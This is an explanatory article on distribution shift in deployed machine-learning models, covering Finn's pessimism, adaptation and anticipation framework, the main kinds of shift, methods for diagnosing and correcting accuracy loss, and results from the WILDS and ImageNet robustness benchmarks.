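# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning: pessimism, adaptation and anticipation

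## What distribution shift is and three ways to respond

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and that of the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here covers both how often each kind of input occurs and which output is correct for it. Engineers train a model on a fixed set of examples and then use it in a clinic, on a website or in a robot, where the examples may differ and its accuracy often falls. A well-known case is a method for estimating the incidence of influenza from search-engine queries. When Ginsberg and colleagues published it in 2009, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the figures of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In February 2013, its estimates were double the agency's figures.

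Chelsea Finn, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used that case in a talk, *Tackling Distribution Shift through Pessimism, Adaptation, and Anticipation*. Finn gave the talk several times in 2021, beginning in February with seminars at University College London and in Toronto. In it, Finn sorts responses to distribution shift into three kinds. Pessimism prepares a model for the worst plausible data, adaptation adjusts the model to the data that arrive, and anticipation involves modeling how the data will change.

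### The assumption behind ordinary training

Ordinary training assumes that training and deployment data share one distribution. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output, or label, yᵢ, ERM looks for the model parameters θ that

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows with the model's error on an example. The average over the training set is a stand-in. As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the real goal is a low expected loss under P, the distribution that produced the data, and P is available only through the sample. If the deployment data come from some other distribution Q, then the expected loss under Q is what matters, and nothing in the formula refers to Q.

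Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on a held-back part of their dataset. This test has the same limitation, because both parts of a single dataset come from the same distribution by default (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018, *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*). A high score on the held-back part is therefore no evidence that the model will stay accurate after a shift.

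### Kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input and its label, p(x, y), equals p(x) p(y | x), the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input. It also equals p(y) p(x | y), the probability of the label times the probability of the input given that label. Most standard names for shifts refer to the factor that has changed.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and now runs at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The model can make more errors even though the correct rule hasn't changed, because it has learned only an approximation of that rule, which tends to be better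 where training examples were plentiful. A classic remedy weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how common such an input is in use to how common it was in training. This can help if night images were rare in the training set, but not if there were none.

Under label shift, by contrast, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months it predicts about that rate. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it. Lipton and colleagues add that the true rate is probably above 5%, because a model trained on a population with almost no pneumonia will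 tend to classify unclear images as healthy.

Label shift can greatly change the probability that an individual patient has a disease. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a coughing patient about a 0.8% chance of having it. At a prevalence of 5%, the chance is about 30%. So p(y | x) has changed too, but anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the change.

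Concept shift allows no such calculation, because the relation between input and correct output has changed. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of the question "Which team does Messi play for?" A language model from before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. That answer is now wrong even though the wording of the question hasn't changed, and only new information about the world can correct the model.

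Subpopulation shift concerns groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, write the whole distribution as a mixture of domains,

P = Σₖ qₖPₖ.

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a user or a year. Pₖ is the distribution of domain k, and qₖ is its share of the total. In subpopulation shift, the shares change but each Pₖ stays the same. Finn reports a filter for toxic online comments with an average test accuracy of 92.2%, but only 69.2% on harmless comments that mention Black people. If an operator moves this filter to a forum where such comments are common, its overall accuracy will drop, even though no type of comment has become harder to judge. For this reason, Koh and colleagues usually score a model on the group where it does worst.

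The mixture formula also covers domains that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a wildlife camera in a new location. Domain generalization is the task of performing well on such domains. The two settings are not sharply separated, since a domain may have appeared in training only very rarely. One WILDS dataset of satellite images deliberately combines them. Its test images come from later years than its training images, but the two sets share regions, and the goal is to perform well in every region.

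These categories are idealizations. A new hospital can bring different scanners, sicker patients and different diagnostic habits at once. In *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, Holzinger and Colletti remark that the different kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics have called covariate shift and label shift insufficient as stand-alone assumptions for common tasks. It analyses a type of shift that arises when one of them follows the other. Definitions also vary. Holzinger and Colletti apply "label shift" to any change in p(y), whereas Lipton and colleagues also require p(x | y) to stay fixed. The stricter definition is more useful in practice because Lipton and colleagues' correction method relies on p(x | y) staying fixed. They write that correcting a model from unlabeled data is impossible without some assumption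 about what training and deployment have in common.

### Time and decisions as sources of shift

The names above describe what has changed in the data but not why. Two causes recur in many deployed systems.

The passing of time can produce any of the kinds of shift. Holzinger and Colletti work with 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, in which hairstyles, clothing and accessories vary by decade, and with scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, in which terminology and the mix of subjects change. Unlike a move between hospitals, time has an order. Next year's data will often resemble this year's more than data from twenty years ago, and a trend may continue.

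The other cause is a decision policy, or rule for choosing actions, that differs from the one behind the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses lung cancer based on whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the records do not include smoking. A model fitted to these records will use aspirin as a sign of smoking and hence of cancer. But hospitals differ in how readily their doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. In a hospital with a very different practice, the model will make systematic errors on patients who take aspirin, even though the biology of the disease and the effect of the drug are the same everywhere.

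The same problem is central to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from records of someone else's decisions, without trying any actions itself. As its new policy improves, it may depart further from the recorded one, and the records contain little or no information about the results of actions nobody took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, says the shift does harm both in training, when the program estimates the value of unfamiliar actions, and in use. In the example in Finn's talk, a policy that did not account for this shift had a success rate of 0%.

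In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "distributional shift" for cases where one of the mechanisms that generate the data has changed, such as the reward or the way the environment responds to actions. A learned policy can also perform poorly in a stable environment if it takes actions its training records don't cover, and they call this a data coverage problem. The distinction matters in practice because a lack of coverage calls for different data or more cautious actions, and tracking the environment won't fix it.

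### Pessimism, adaptation and anticipation

Finn's abstract for the talk, *Principles for Tackling Distribution Shift*, promises the most general form of each principle. Pessimism, which she glosses as "prepare for the worst", replaces the average loss of ERM with a worst case:

minimize over θ the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of the expected loss under Q.

The uncertainty set 𝒬 contains the distributions the developer wants to protect against. If it contained only the training distribution, the formula would reduce to the ordinary training objective. This family of methods is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and most of the difficulty is in choosing 𝒬. Sagawa and colleagues caution that a very broad set can yield an overly pessimistic model, which gives up accuracy to guard against distributions that will never occur. A narrow set may leave out the shift that does occur. In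 reinforcement learning, pessimistic methods give low value estimates to states and actions that the records do not cover, so that the program avoids them.

A model from pessimistic training normally stays fixed once it is in use, and for some shifts no fixed model works well. Finn illustrates this with handwriting recognition, an example Marvin Zhang (2020) describes in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*. The same handwritten character could be one writer's "2" with a loop and another writer's "a" in the two-storey form common in print. A fixed model that receives only the image must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong for one of the writers. More training data would not help, and a worst-case objective could at most change which writer gets the wrong answer. The writer's other characters help, even without labels. If this person's clear "2"s have no loops,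 the looped character is probably an "a".

Adaptation uses such evidence. In general it takes a small amount of data from the new domain and adjusts the model before or while the model makes predictions. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, of whom Finn is one, write the version without labels in two steps. An adjustment rule h turns the original parameters θ and a batch of K unlabeled inputs into new parameters,

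θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K),

and the model then predicts with θ′ in place of θ. They tried this on an ambiguous character of the kind just described, with a model that they had trained specifically to adapt. Given two unlabeled characters from the writer, the model answered "2", which was wrong. Given 50, including other "2"s and "a"s by the same hand, it switched to "a". An ordinary ERM model got the character wrong.

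Unlabeled inputs are useful only if they carry information about how inputs map to labels in the new domain. When the inputs and that mapping vary independently, Zhang and colleagues note, knowing the inputs brings no benefit. For example, a page of a stranger's handwriting would not help you tell whether the looped character is a "2" or an "a" if the page contained no other examples of either.

Anticipation means preparing for a shift before the new data arrive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) formalizes this for an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Hidden parameters z, such as the wind or the position of a goal, determine how the environment behaves. They stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes according to a rule p(zⁱ⁺¹ | zⁱ). The current values can therefore help predict the next ones, just as a clear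 sky makes rain unlikely in the next moment. The agent learns the rule from experience, forecasts z for the coming episode, and chooses its actions with a policy that takes the forecast as an input. Training maximizes the expected reward under the forecast, whereas ERM would treat past conditions as a fair sample of future ones.

Finn orders the three responses by how much they assume, from pessimism (the least) through adaptation to anticipation (the most). Pessimism, she argues, makes few assumptions, is often open to theoretical analysis, and is a powerful tool against two problems: differences between decision policies and spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but do not hold in use. Adaptation assumes that some data from the new domain are available, but a small amount can help a lot. Anticipation assumes that the change is predictable,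 so that the model can prepare for the shift before it happens. In some environments the model can even influence the shift, for instance when the change comes from another agent reacting to the model's actions.

The arrow is a rough guide. Finn acknowledges that one of the more successful pessimistic methods requires group labels for the training examples, which is a considerable demand, while some forms of adaptation need only the inputs a deployed model already receives.

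No theorem establishes that these are the only three responses, or that they are distinct. Subbaswamy and colleagues use two categories instead. Their "reactive" methods use data from the target domain, and their "proactive" methods cannot. They count worst-case training as proactive, along with their own approach of removing unstable relationships from the model. The line between a fixed and an adaptive model also depends on what one counts as the input. A recognizer that reads a whole page at once can resolve the looped character without changing its parameters. Yang and colleagues list in-context learning, in which a user adds worked examples to a language model's prompt, as a form of domain adaptation, even though the parameters don't change.

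Methods can combine these strategies. The agent of Xie and colleagues adapts by inferring the current hidden parameters from its latest experience, and anticipates by using the result to forecast the next ones. A model that must stay frozen depends entirely on foresight during training. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) observes that such a model cannot recover if the data move beyond what its developers prepared for.

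## Finding out which kind of shift a system faces

The right response to a fall in accuracy depends on what has changed. If a model now receives more of the inputs it has always handled poorly, retraining it on reweighted old data may be enough. If the correct output for a given input has changed, old data can be misleading, and the operator needs new labels or new variables. Real shifts usually mix the two, so the operator has to work out how much of the fall in accuracy comes from each.

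### Splitting a fall in performance

One way to do this starts from the factorization p(x) p(y | x). As before, P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. Let r(x) be the model's average loss on input x when labels follow the training relation, and r′(x) its average loss on x when they follow the relation in use. Write L(P, r) for the average of r over inputs from P. The loss has risen from L(P, r) to L(Q, r′), and we would like to change the inputs and the relation one at a time. But r(x) is defined only for inputs that occur in training, and r′(x) only for inputs that occur in use.

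Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this with an intermediate distribution S, which concentrates on inputs that are common in both places:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The rise in loss is then the sum of three differences:

- L(S, r) − L(P, r), the loss from meeting more of the familiar inputs that the model finds hard;
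- L(S, r′) − L(S, r), the loss from a changed relation between input and output;
- L(Q, r′) − L(S, r′), the loss on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a model predicts whether people have a job. Its training data are 80% people under 25 and 20% older people, but the population it serves is 20% under 25 and 80% older. Its error rate rises from 5% in training to 10% in use for the younger group, and from 20% to 30% for the older group. Its overall error rate rises from 8% to 26%. The shared distribution S is half young and half older, which gives an error rate of 12.5% with the old group rates and 20% with the new ones. Of the 18 percentage points of extra error, 4.5 come from the larger share of older people in S than in training, 7.5 from a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and 6 from the further increase in older people between S and the population served.

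With real data nobody knows p(x) and q(x), but a second classifier can stand in for them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out data from the training distribution and on labeled data from use.
2. Pool the inputs from both sources and train a classifier to tell which source each one came from. Call its estimated probability that x came from use d(x).
3. Weight each training-distribution example by d(x) and each example from use by 1 − d(x). If the samples differ in size, divide both weights by (1 − α)d(x) + α(1 − d(x)), where α is the share of the pooled data that came from use.
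4. Compute the weighted average loss in each sample. These two numbers estimate L(S, r) and L(S, r′).
5. Put the four averages in order and subtract each from the next.

Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with shifts they had constructed so that they knew the cause. They trained an employment model in West Virginia without any information on education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the recorded features and employment. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training data from Maryland. The line between covariate shift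 and concept shift therefore depends on which variables the dataset contains, because a change in the frequency of an unrecorded variable looks like a change in the relation.

They then trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to the general population. This time the method traced the loss mainly to inputs that were rare in training, and training on more samples from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, more of the loss came from harder inputs that did appear in training, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

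The method needs labels from deployment, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one. It also requires choosing a definition of the shared distribution, though Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions led to similar conclusions. They regard the division between the two input terms as partly arbitrary. The method can't compare r and r′ for inputs outside the shared region, so if the relation between inputs and labels has changed there too, it counts the resulting drop in performance as input shift.

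### Importance weighting and overlap

The classic remedy for covariate shift weights each training example by the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If p(y | x) has not changed, the weighted average loss over the training distribution is

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x) = Σ q(x) r(x),

which is the average loss in use. The classifier from the decomposition also supplies the ratio. With samples of equal size, w(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)).

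The cancellation works only where p(x) is above zero, so weighting cannot help a vision model whose training set has no night images. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

Even with full overlap, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of

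Σ q(x)²/p(x) − 1,

which grows quickly where q is large and p is small. In the employment example, young people get a weight of 0.25 and older people a weight of 4, so the variance is 2.25. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted examples carry about as much information as n/(1 + variance) ordinary ones, so 10,000 training examples are worth about 3,100. If only 1% of the training data were older people, each of them would get a weight of 80, and the same 10,000 examples would be worth about 160.

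Cortes and colleagues describe a case in which the training inputs and the inputs in use follow bell curves with the same center, but the spread is 1 in training and 10 in use. Every input that occurs in use can in principle occur in training, but a training sample contains very few points far from the center, and these get such large weights that they determine which model the algorithm selects. For bell curves, the variance of the weights is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the spread in use. In a two-dimensional experiment, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples when this ratio was 0.3, but learning succeeded fairly quickly when it was 0.75. Capping the largest weights is a popular fix, but Cortes and colleagues warn that it does not always improve performance.

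The weights in the decomposition are more stable because d(x) and 1 − d(x) can't exceed 1, so an operator can often diagnose a shift that is too large for reweighting to repair.

### Label shift and prior odds

Label shift can make a model much less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a disease (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (90% specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20% have the disease, the test flags 180 of the 200 sick people and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 alarms are right, or 69%. If prevalence falls to 2%, the test flags 18 of 20 sick people and 98 of 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so there is no increase in error to decompose.

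The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Bayes' rule says that

odds after an alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.9/0.1 = 9. It depends only on p(x | y), which label shift does not change. The prior odds fall from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204, so the odds after an alarm fall from 2.25 to about 0.18. These odds correspond to the earlier probabilities of 69% and 16%.

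The same step corrects a model that outputs probabilities, without retraining, provided the probabilities were accurate to begin with. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old (here about 0.082), and converts the result back to a probability. A predicted 95% chance of disease becomes about 61%.

The operator needs the new prevalence and, under pure label shift, can calculate it from the alarm rate. If v is the prevalence, the test flags a share of patients equal to 0.9v + 0.1(1 − v), or 0.1 + 0.8v. An alarm rate of 11.6% therefore implies a prevalence of 2%. The method of Lipton and colleagues extends this calculation to any number of classes, using the rates at which the model confuses one class with another on held-out data.

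However, the alarm rate would also be 11.6% if prevalence had stayed at 20% and sensitivity had dropped to 18%, perhaps because of a new variant of the disease. An operator who relied on the formula would then conclude that the disease had become rare, when the test was missing 82% of cases.

### The limits of unlabeled data

Analyzing the inputs more carefully will not always settle such questions. Two worlds could have the same inputs at the same frequencies, with yes-or-no labels that follow the training relation in one world and are all reversed in the other. An algorithm with labeled training data and unlabeled data from deployment receives the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the algorithm's two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. A complete reversal is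 extreme, but the same argument applies to any group of inputs whose relation to the labels may have changed.

It would be natural to hope that assuming covariate shift, which rules out such reversals, would make adaptation safe. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that it does not. They consider any algorithm that has labeled training data but only unlabeled data from use, and they examine three assumptions:

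- covariate shift holds;
- the two input distributions are similar, in the sense that they give nearly equal probability to every set of inputs on which two candidate classifiers could disagree;
- some candidate classifier has a low error rate in both places.

According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), adaptation succeeds if the inputs in training and deployment are similar and some classifier works well on both. Covariate shift with only one of these conditions does not guarantee success. Whether such a classifier exists depends on the labels in deployment, so unlabeled data cannot confirm it.

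One of their examples uses points on a line. Training inputs sit at the odd multiples of some tiny number and are all labelled 0. Inputs seen in deployment sit at the even multiples and are all labelled 1. Each candidate classifier outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets, so none has conflicting labels. The two sets are so finely interleaved that these classifiers can barely distinguish their distributions. Yet the best classifier for the training data is wrong on nearly every input in deployment.

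Labels rarely alternate like this in practice, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation often works. They argue that covariate shift by itself does not rule out alternating labels. When there are far more possible inputs than either sample contains, as with photographs, the same input will hardly ever appear twice, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Adaptation usually depends on a further assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar labels.

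The data an algorithm receives can't always show whether importance weighting will help. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look the same in all of these data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Unlabeled data can still be useful under the right assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings in which the algorithm needs very large samples, but most of the examples can be unlabeled inputs from deployment.

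Cai and colleagues found a practical counterpart in satellite images. The task is to classify land use in images from 2016 or later, after training on images from before 2013. They examined domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabeled new images to learn features that are distributed similarly in both periods. This reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, and the method did no better on the new images than ordinary training.

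### Evidence from tabular data

How often the relation changes in practice is an empirical question, and the best evidence concerns tables of records about people, places and events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, assembled a benchmark called WhyShift from five such datasets. They applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall. (Their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same quantity.) The individual cases vary widely:

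| Data and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

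Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. A census record contains little about the local economy, for example, so people with the same education and occupation can have different incomes in Puerto Rico and California. They expect strong changes of this kind to be less common in vision and language, where the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label. Most of the shifts they studied are between places, and changed inputs dominated the only shift over time in the table. The 87.2% is therefore not a good estimate for an image classifier, or for a model used in the same place over time. In a later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, last revised in 2024, changes in the relation between inputs and labels were again the most common kind.

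The same tools can locate the change. Liu and colleagues fit one model to the training data and another to the target data, both weighted towards the shared distribution. They then use a shallow decision tree to find the inputs for which the two models' predictions differ most. When the models predicted income in California and Puerto Rico, the predictions differed most for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. An operator with a small budget for new labels could collect them from such a group first.

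Many operators have no labels for the data their systems receive in use, at least at first, and want to know whether a change in the inputs is harming performance. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study this problem for tabular foundation models in *When to Trust a PFN*. These models are networks, pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets, that take a labeled table as context and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. The researchers compared 14 shifts, calling a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points and benign otherwise.

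Methods that look only for a difference in the inputs did badly on the benign shifts. D-MMD, a standard comparison of the two input distributions, gave an alarm for every batch in five of the seven benign shifts. One of these was on a dataset of adult incomes, where the shift had raised accuracy by 9.4 points.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector, CALD, that briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labeled set from the original distribution. If the new batch resembles the original data, these goals conflict, and the loss on the labeled set stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions there without much effect elsewhere, so this loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in about 95% of trial runs on unshifted data.

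With the foundation model TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% for the seventh, a heart-disease dataset. It raised no alarm on the adult incomes, but it flagged every batch in two other benign cases, bank marketing and hospital readmission for diabetes. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such false alarms are hard to avoid because accuracy depends on how many inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas a detector based on features also reacts to movement elsewhere. The headline results are somewhat favorable because the researchers used known shifted data to choose a learning rate for each dataset, though a fixed rate performed about as well on average. CALD is not designed to detect concept shift or pure label shift, so either could be present when it raises no alarm.

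### Questions to ask and the data that answer them

| Question | Data that answer it |
|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | Unlabeled inputs from training and from use, with a classifier that tries to tell them apart |
| Do the training data cover the new inputs? | The same inputs; where the classifier is almost certain, there is little overlap |
| Has the frequency of outcomes changed? | A random sample of labels from use, or the model's predictions and its held-out confusion rates if p(x \| y) is stable |
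| Has the relation between input and output changed? | Labels from use for inputs that are also common in training |
| Is a missing variable responsible? | That variable for labeled cases from both sources; adding it to the model should shrink the loss from a changed relation |
| Has the way of recording the data changed? | Records of new equipment, forms, coding rules and decision policies |
| Has the shift done harm? | Labels from use, scored on the measure that matters, such as the share of alarms that are right |

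Labelling about 320 randomly chosen cases is enough to estimate an error rate near 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Splitting the loss into its parts takes more labels, because the weighting reduces the effective sample size.

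## Measuring how much a model degrades before release

Cai and colleagues' decomposition requires labeled data from deployment, which developers do not have before release. Developers usually imitate the shift instead with data they already have, by training on some hospitals, countries or years and testing on others. They then use the drop in accuracy to predict how much the model will degrade in deployment. The prediction's usefulness depends on what they compare the new score with and how closely the imitated shift resembles the actual one.

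### Separating shift from difficulty

The obvious method is to compare one model's scores on held-out data from the training domains and on data from new domains. But the model may score lower on the new domains partly because they are harder. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to find each head of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. Models that Koh and colleagues trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America, a gap of 25.9 percentage points. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart. If the test regions are harder, even a model trained there would score lower.

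To remove this effect, the researchers kept the test images the same and changed the training data. They swapped half of the images from each test location into the training set, keeping its size the same, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3%, while the model trained only on European data scored 49.6% on the same images. In this "mixed-to-test" comparison, the shift lowers the score by 13.7 points, about half of the raw gap. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because the mixed model has to fit both sets of regions, whereas a model trained only on the test regions could specialize.

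Results vary widely by location. In one session at Maricopa in the United States, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat, the mixed model scored only 48.9% and the European model 17.9%. These images are both hard in themselves and unfamiliar to the European model. In Saskatoon, Canada, the two models scored 78.3% and 77.1%, so moving from Europe did almost no harm.

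Training only on the new domains would give a cleaner comparison, but it requires as many labeled examples from them as from the old ones. The simple comparison is good enough when many domains are split at random between training and testing, since neither group should then be harder on average. Koh and colleagues use it for wildlife cameras and software repositories for this reason.

The effect of a shift on accuracy needs more care to measure in tumor detection. The Camelyon17 dataset consists of small patches from slides of lymph-node tissue. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. Models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) on three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the same three, but only 70.3% of patches from a new hospital. To check how much of this gap came from the shift, the researchers moved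 one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This suggests that the shift causes at least half of the 23-point gap, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital's slides.

The table gives eight of the ten WILDS results for ERM models, as of 2021.

| Task and shift | Measure | Basis of comparison | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
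|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors, new hospital | Accuracy | Training hospitals | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal species, new cameras | Macro F1 | Training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | Training repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Wheat heads, new countries | Accuracy | Mixed training data | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed training data | 48.6% | 32.3% |
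| Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | Mixed training data | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Star ratings of reviews, new users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | Average over reviews | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | Accuracy for the worst group | Average over comments | 92.2% | 56.0% |

Both scores for toxic comments come from the same model and the same test set. Koh and colleagues sorted comments by which of eight identities they mention and by whether they are toxic, which gives 16 groups. For example, accuracy on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam was 57.4%. Accuracy may differ between groups partly because some are harder to classify, since the people who labeled the comments may disagree more about some subjects than others. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training on one group alone,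 because some groups have too little data. Comments that mention Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

The choice of measure can hide a loss in performance. On the photographs from new cameras, average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but macro F1 fell by 16 points. Macro F1 scores each species separately and gives rare species as much weight as common ones, so an ecologist who tracks endangered animals needs that measure.

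Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, so these gaps do not show how often a shift does harm. They left out several real shifts that made little difference. Models that list the objects in a driving scene did about as well in new places, weather and times of day, and models that judge the sentiment of reviews lost little across many product categories and years. Another rejected dataset covers pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Accuracy varied greatly by race and location, but training on the groups with the worst results did not help. The researchers conclude that the data for these groups are noisier, perhaps because of biased policing, so treating the gap as distribution shift would not address its cause.

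### Manufactured and natural shifts

Collecting and labeling data from new places is expensive, so many researchers create a shift artificially. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, simulated fog or snow, and compression errors to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers. ImageNet-C costs little to produce and is exactly repeatable, and it has become a common test for methods that adapt a model during use. ImageNetV2 instead contains new, unaltered photographs, which Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on the old and new test sets, but models do worse on the new one.

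In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to find out whether a model that copes with artificial fog also copes with new photographs. They first had to separate robustness from general quality, because a better model tends to score higher on every test set. A higher score on shifted images therefore does not prove that a model handles the shift any better.

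They therefore fitted a curve, β, to models that had received no special robustness training. For each accuracy on the standard test, β gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted one. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test.

Suppose that, for ordinary models, a shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so β predicts 66.7% on the shifted test. For a model with 90% standard accuracy, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and β predicts 81.8%. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 80%. Both lose ten points, but A has an effective robustness of +3.3 points and B of −1.8. B is still the better choice for someone who only needs a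 model for the shifted data, because it is right more often. Effective robustness is for judging whether what makes A different is worth copying.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still lower accuracy on the shifted test. Suppose a developer made model A by applying a training technique to an ordinary model that scored 88% on the standard test and 78.6% on the shifted one. The technique raised effective robustness from zero to 3.3 points but cut shifted accuracy by 8.6 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they say a useful technique should improve both measures. Adversarial training, in which a model practices on images with small alterations designed to fool it, often failed to improve both. On video frames that people can barely tell apart, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet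 among models with the common ResNet-50 architecture, the technique lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Robustness to artificial shifts poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. No single artificial shift consistently predicted the natural ones, though some, such as altered brightness, did better than others.

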